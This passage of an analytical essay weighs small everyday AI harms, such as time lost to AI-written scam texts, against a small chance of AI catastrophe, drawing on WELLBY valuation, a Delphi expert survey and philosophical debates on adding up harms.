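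The estimate that chatbots are worth $172 billion a year to American users rests on asking people about giving up chatbots while others keep using them, so the same problem could affect it. Researchers could test this by offering entire classes or offices a month without AI, though they would need to recruit nearly everyone in each group for the offer to be believable.

### Life satisfaction

Rich people can afford to demand more for giving something up, so prices give their preferences more weight. Measuring life satisfaction instead avoids this, because a one-point change counts equally for everybody. The usual unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, a one-point change on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. British Treasury guidance from 2021 recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000, so that departments can include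 effects such as loneliness in cost-benefit analyses.

The WELLBY suits harms that are fairly serious for a minority. If a companion app lowered the life satisfaction of 1,000 heavy users by half a point for a year, the loss would be 500 WELLBYs, or £6.5 million. Valuing the users' time at an hourly wage would not capture this loss. A trial could detect the effect with about 250 people in each group, assuming answers have a standard deviation of two points.

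The same method can't detect most everyday harms. Suppose a worse feed lowers average life satisfaction by 0.01 points, as it would if one person in 100 answered 6 instead of 7. Across 100 million people, that is a loss of a million WELLBYs a year, worth £13 billion, but a trial would need about 630,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. A smaller trial would probably find no effect, which sceptics might take as proof that the feed was harmless. Advocates could also claim the £13 billion loss by assuming the 0.01-point drop without measuring it.

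### What incident databases record

Entries in AI incident databases describe things that happened. In the AI Incident Database, volunteer editors group media reports about the same event into one incident. In the data that Rao and colleagues used, each incident had about five reports on average.

In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published a framework for classifying AI incidents consistently. It defines AI harm by four elements: a person or thing that is harmed, an event or issue that causes the harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The framework separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as loss of privacy.

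A wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match has all four elements. The office worker's day is harder to classify. She can't tell whether AI wrote the delivery text, so she can't establish the link. The flood videos involve AI, but there is no obvious moment when they harmed her. Her morning with the supplier report arguably qualifies, since she lost three hours to a chatbot's contradictory delivery times, but no newspaper will report it.

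Li and colleagues want people to be able to report a harmful pattern in their chatbot conversations without picking out one offending sentence. That would help investigators find harms that build up slowly, but it wouldn't show how common they are, because people who had no trouble don't file reports. Researchers need a random sample that includes those people to estimate the total.

The number of entries in an incident database doesn't measure harm. One wrongful arrest and one scam that reaches a million phones could each be a single entry. If the number of entries doubles, AI may be causing twice as much harm, or journalists may be reporting more of it.

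### A worked estimate

To estimate an everyday harm well, researchers need to define the outcome, compare it with what would have happened without AI, subtract any time or money AI saves, show how the loss is spread, and report the result as a range. The time Americans lose to scam messages is a convenient example.

This estimate covers the time adults spend recognising and getting rid of messages they suspect are scams. It leaves out stolen money, which needs its own estimate, and the harm from ignoring a real warning from a bank. Based on the polling figure of 58%, about 150 million adults get scam attempts every day. The other inputs are assumptions. To isolate the effect of AI, the estimate includes only the share of this time that people would not have lost if scammers had no AI. AI filters offset some of that loss by catching messages that people would otherwise have had to read.

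net hours = people × seconds a day × 365 ÷ 3,600 × share due to AI × share left after savings

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 million | 150 million | 150 million |
| Seconds per person per day | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Share due to AI | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Share left after savings | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Net hours per year | 1.1 million | 16 million | 228 million |
| Net cost at $20.27 an hour | $23 million | $324 million | $4.6 billion |

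The high estimate is 200 times the low one, but this exaggerates the uncertainty, because the three assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If they vary independently, and each has a 90% chance of being within its range, the cost has a 90% chance of being between about $60 million and $1.7 billion. (This assumes that each input is lognormally distributed, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative.) The true cost could be below zero if AI filters save people more time than AI-written scams waste, but the table assumes they don't.

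Valuing the time at twice the usual rate, as transport officials do for waiting, would double the cost. The assumptions about AI's share and the number of seconds can each change it tenfold. Research on those two inputs would therefore improve the estimate far more than research on the value of time.

In the middle case the average loss is about six minutes per person per year, worth $2.16. The average would be misleading if some people get many more messages or find them harder to judge. If a tenth of the recipients account for half the lost time, each of them loses about 32 minutes a year and everyone else loses less than four. Even 32 minutes is not much, so the case for acting on this harm would have to come from the total time lost across all recipients, or from the money that scammers steal.

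Under the middle assumptions, all scam messages, with or without AI, cost about $3.1 billion a year. Groundwork Collaborative puts the cost of spam and robocalls at over $32 billion. The figures cover different things, and answering a call takes longer than deleting a text, but a tenfold gap suggests that the assumed ten seconds a day could be too low.

Researchers could measure the time lost by asking a random sample of people to install an app that records how long messages from unknown senders stay open. AI's share of that time is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same year without chatbots. One option would be to compare the growth of scam messages in different languages. Before 2022, scammers could write passable English, but many presumably wrote poor Finnish or Hungarian. If scam messages have since increased much faster in those languages than in English, and filters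 and reporting habits have changed in similar ways, AI is a likely cause of the difference. This would give a minimum estimate of AI's effect, because it would miss any scam messages AI has added in English.

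## Comparing many small losses with a small chance of disaster

Whether wasted time is worse than a possible disaster depends mostly on how many people the disaster would kill. If a billion people each lose five minutes a day, the total loss is probably greater than the expected loss from a 1% chance that a million people die. A 1% chance of human extinction is far worse than either. These totals are a poor guide to what to work on, though, because extra money may do little to change a large problem. Some philosophers deny that any number of wasted minutes can add up to something worse than a death.

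### What 272 experts expected

In late 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries rated the severity of the 24 risks in the MIT repository on a single scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Of the specialists, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 93 of the 272 claimed expertise in fraud and 111 in overreliance.

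The main question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces on its website, was how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030 under "business as usual", meaning that governments and companies took no extra precautions. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
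| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The full scale covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, democracy and the environment, but not lost time. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level.

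They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They also answered for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
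| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power concentrated in the hands of those who control AI | 18.0% | 11% |
| Developers or states racing at the expense of safety | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Fraud was not among the five most severe risks or the five most often named as a top concern. Overreliance ranked 20th for severity but eighth as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed part of what worried experts about overreliance. One expert described a gradual loss of judgement that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which is hard to express in deaths or dollars. Even so, the experts estimated that each of the 24 risks, including fraud and overreliance, had at least a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe with mitigations in place.

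On the Delphi scale, a risk can reach the catastrophic level without killing anyone. Small frauds, such as fake delivery texts, can add up to that level: five hundred million frauds of $200 each would cost $100 billion. California's SB 53 counts only single incidents, but the Delphi scale doesn't have this restriction. One expert wrote that AI scams had already passed the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", apparently after dividing $100 billion by five years. Because the study counts some accumulated everyday harm as catastrophe, its results can't show which of the two is worse.

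Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The experts' answers don't support that reading, because nobody recorded how many of their points were for deaths rather than financial losses or damage to democracy.

The two thresholds are also far apart in value. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some existing risks already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss is neither "severe" nor "catastrophic".

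The scale also measures gross harm. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. Others were unsure what to compare AI with. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), which announced the study, Vasco Grilo asks how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. He suggests that if they would hardly change, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that already existed.

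The probabilities may also be too high because the panelists work on AI risk and some of them volunteered. Earlier research found that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of far larger disasters by 2030, such as 800 million deaths, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

Combining the 24 figures is also a mistake because the categories overlap, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding them up for that reason. Eighteen risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would give an 85% chance of at least one, but that calculation assumes the risks are independent.

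### Five minutes a day against a 1% chance

A direct comparison needs a common unit, and waking hours are convenient because people lose them both to wasted time and to early death. Someone who lives for 80 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has about 467,000 waking hours. If a billion people each lose five minutes a day to scam messages, workslop and feeds they regret, they lose about 30 billion hours a year, equal to the waking hours in 65,000 such lifetimes.

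However, a wasted hour is not as bad as an hour lost to early death. Let w be the ratio of the first harm to the second, so if w is 0.1, a wasted hour is a tenth as bad.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance over five years of a disaster that kills a million people, each with 40 years left to live. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths over the five years, or 2,000 a year. Since each victim loses half a lifetime, that is 1,000 lifetimes a year. The two losses are equal when

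w = (p × D × L) / (T × H)

Here p is the probability of the disaster, D is the number of deaths, L is the waking hours each victim loses, T is the number of years and H is the hours wasted per year. With these figures,

w = (0.01 × 1,000,000 × 233,600) / (5 × 30.4 billion) ≈ 0.015

So the wasted time is worse if a wasted hour is more than about 1.5% as bad as an hour of life lost. By the official American values described earlier, $20.27 for an hour of unpaid time and about $105 for an hour lost to early death, a wasted hour is about 19% as bad. An hour of regretted scrolling, which cost the worker about $6, is about 6% as bad, still well above 1.5%.

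A 1% chance over five years of human extinction, with all eight billion people dying, means an expected 16 million deaths a year, the equivalent of 8 million full lifetimes. That is 123 times the wasted time even if w is 1. If w is 0.19, the wasted time is worse only if the chance of extinction over five years is below about 1 in 64,000. Counting future generations would lower that threshold much further, but would also bring back the problem that tiny probabilities of vast losses can dominate any decision.

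The next table changes the assumptions of the million-death comparison. The wasted time is worse whenever w is above the figure on the right.

| Assumption | w at which the losses are equal |
|---|---|
| As above: 1% chance of a million deaths, five minutes a day | 1.5% |
| 0.1% chance of a million deaths | 0.15% |
| People lose one minute a day instead of five | 8% |
| AI causes only a tenth of the wasted time | 15% |
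| 1% chance of 10 million deaths | 15% |
| 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths | 12% |
| 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths | 430% |
| 1% chance of extinction | 12,300% |

With w at 19%, changing one assumption at a time doesn't reverse the result unless the disaster is very large, but changing two can. If AI causes only a tenth of the wasted time and the disaster would kill 10 million people, w would have to be above 150% for wasted time to be worse. The forecasting tournaments don't settle which is worse, because wasted time is worse under their lowest estimate and disaster is more than 20 times worse under their highest.

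The five-minute figure is the weakest assumption on the everyday side. In the survey by Liebscher and colleagues, workslop wasted an average of about three and a half minutes of American desk workers' time per working day, but nobody has measured anything similar for a billion people. Some of that time would have been wasted even without AI. The time AI saves should count as well. If the same billion people each saved the 53 minutes a week that American workers report on average, the saving would exceed the assumed loss of 35 minutes, leaving no net loss to compare with the disaster.

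The 1% should be the amount by which AI raises the chance of disaster. If AI also helps prevent pandemics or wars, the net figure is lower.

### Total harm and the effect of further effort

Even a correct comparison of total harm wouldn't show where to spend the next $100 million. Suppose w is 19%, so the wasted time is equivalent to about 12,500 lifetimes a year. A better message filter might save each person three seconds a day, or 1% of the wasted time, which is worth 125 lifetimes a year. If the same money could cut the chance of the million-death disaster from 1% to 0.8%, it would save 200. The money would then do more good if spent on preventing the disaster, even though the disaster is the smaller problem by total harm.

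Extinction is a far larger problem than wasted time, but research to reduce its risk can still save fewer lifetimes than the filter. Lowering a 1% chance of extinction to 0.99999% would save 80 lifetimes a year, while lowering it to 0.9999% would save 800. The time the filter saves can be measured with a stopwatch, but nobody could observe which of these two reductions the research had achieved.

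This is some reason to prefer the filter, but not a decisive one. A funder who thinks the two results are equally likely should expect the research to save 440 lifetimes a year, more than three times as many as the filter. She should expect the filter to save more only if she gives the better result less than about a 6% chance. If the research could also make extinction more likely, as some safety work might, she would have to subtract the expected loss of life.

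Experts in the Delphi study expected pragmatic mitigations to lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. If all of that reduction applied to disasters that kill a million people, it would save 100,000 lives in expectation, worth $1 trillion at $10 million per life. If it applied only to losses of $100 billion, it would be worth $10 billion. A $50 billion programme that achieved this reduction would be well worth the money in the first case but not in the second.

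Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what the mitigations would cost or which ones would work, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The largest reductions were for risks that started with high probabilities, partly because those had further to fall. The study therefore ranks dangers, and a government that used it to rank projects would be assuming that every danger is equally easy to reduce.

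Further effort can also achieve more when a risk has been neglected, and companies don't seem to concentrate on the risks that worry experts most. In their later study of the world's 100 largest companies, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. That could mean that there are still easy ways to reduce some severe risks, or that most companies can do little about them. A supermarket chain can train its staff to recognise fake invoices, but it has no obvious way to prevent an arms race between AI developers.

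Governments rarely have to choose only one problem. The first few million dollars spent on blocking scam texts probably achieve more than the hundredth million, and the same is probably true of research on catastrophic risk. A government should therefore fund both until an extra dollar would do equal good in each, which is the rule Jones applies to safety and consumption. That could easily mean spending ten times as much on one as on the other. An individual researcher is less able to split their time, since half a career in each field may be worth less than a whole career in either.

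### Whether small losses to different people add up

All these sums assume that one person's wasted minutes can be added to another's and weighed against a third person's death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross defends this assumption in "Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives" (1997). He accepts that one death is a better outcome than a large enough number of mild headaches.

His argument proceeds by small steps. One death is presumably better than a great many people suffering an injury almost as bad as death. That is better than far more people suffering a slightly milder injury, and so on, until the injury is a headache. If "better than" carries over from step to step, one death is better than some very large number of headaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step fails, or accept that outcome A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better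 than C.

Norcross also thinks people already accept such trades. A much lower speed limit would save lives, but few people believe governments must impose one, even though the main drawback would be longer journeys.

T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known example on the other side in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A technician at a television station is trapped under equipment that is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. In his view, a moral principle has to be justifiable to each person separately. The technician can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. The viewers' objections don't add up to a stronger one, because no viewer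 suffers the combined loss.

Most people share Scanlon's reaction to the case, but refusing to add at all would seem, strangely, to favour saving one person from death over saving a million people from paralysis. Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014). We add up people's claims to help, but only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A claim is strong enough if the person who has it could reasonably put her own interest ahead of that of a stranger with the strongest claim. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches never count against a death, but someone might be allowed to let a stranger die to avoid becoming paralysed, so enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death.

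Under this compromise, whether we should choose one option over another can depend on whether a third is available, because adding a stronger claim can make weaker ones stop counting. Voorhoeve accepts this drawback. The compromise still fits many people's intuitions better than either extreme, and it makes the size of each person's loss crucial. Ten seconds spent on a fake text could never count against a death, but a fraud that left a pensioner unable to heat her home might.

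Losing five minutes a day is harder to classify. The loss is trivial on any one day, but over 60 years it adds up to about 1,825 hours, or nearly four months of waking life. Hardly anyone would excuse a man who let a stranger drown to save five minutes, but many would excuse him if the rescue would have taken four months of his life. So Voorhoeve's test could produce different results depending on whether the claim covers a day or a lifetime.

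Derek Parfit's work suggests that we should consider the accumulated loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends up in severe pain. The torturers then change their method so that each turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people.

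Each scam text takes up only ten seconds of the recipient's time, but someone who receives 30 a day loses five minutes. A sender can't excuse himself by saying his own text made no real difference.

But Parfit's example doesn't show that small losses to different people add up. Each of his victims suffers severe pain, so Scanlon could condemn the torturers without adding one person's pain to another's. If a billion people only ever received one fake text each, the total would still be 2.8 million hours, but nobody would suffer more than ten seconds' annoyance. Norcross would count that total as a serious loss, but Scanlon would not.

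### When the disaster is only a risk

Scanlon's technician is certainly in pain, but nobody knows who would die in a disaster that may never happen. One can therefore ask what each person stands to lose before anyone knows the outcome.

If everyone is equally exposed, a 1% chance over five years of a disaster that kills a million people gives each person about a one-in-four-million chance of dying from it each year. For someone with 40 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about three and a half minutes of waking life a year. Someone who wastes five minutes a day loses 30 hours a year. It would be sensible for her to choose getting that time back over removing her risk from the disaster, unless a wasted minute is less than about 0.2% as bad as a lost minute of waking life (w below 0.2%). This choice compares only her own losses, so it doesn't depend on adding up small losses across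 many people.

The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for extinction. With a 1% chance of extinction over five years, each person loses about 467 waking hours a year in expectation, compared with the 30 hours they waste. Even someone who thought wasting an hour was as bad as losing it to death should prefer to remove the risk of extinction. So if the 1% figure is right, the case for treating extinction as the greater harm doesn't depend on adding up losses to different people.

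Critics object that this approach hides the victims. If the disaster happens, a million people will die, and it is a weak answer to say that each of them once had only a tiny chance of dying. The technician might also have accepted a tiny risk when he took the job, but that wouldn't justify leaving him there until the match ended. Philosophers distinguish judging a policy ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, from judging it ex post, by what people eventually suffer. Speed limits are easier to defend ex ante, because nearly every driver gains from shorter journeys and runs only a small extra risk.

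The ex ante argument is also much weaker when some people face more risk than others. Suppose the million deaths would all occur among 10 million people who live in countries with poor hospitals. Each of them would have a one-in-1,000 chance of dying over the five years, an expected loss of about 47 waking hours a year. Someone who wastes five minutes a day loses 30 hours a year, so even if w were 1, each of those 10 million people would have a stronger complaint.
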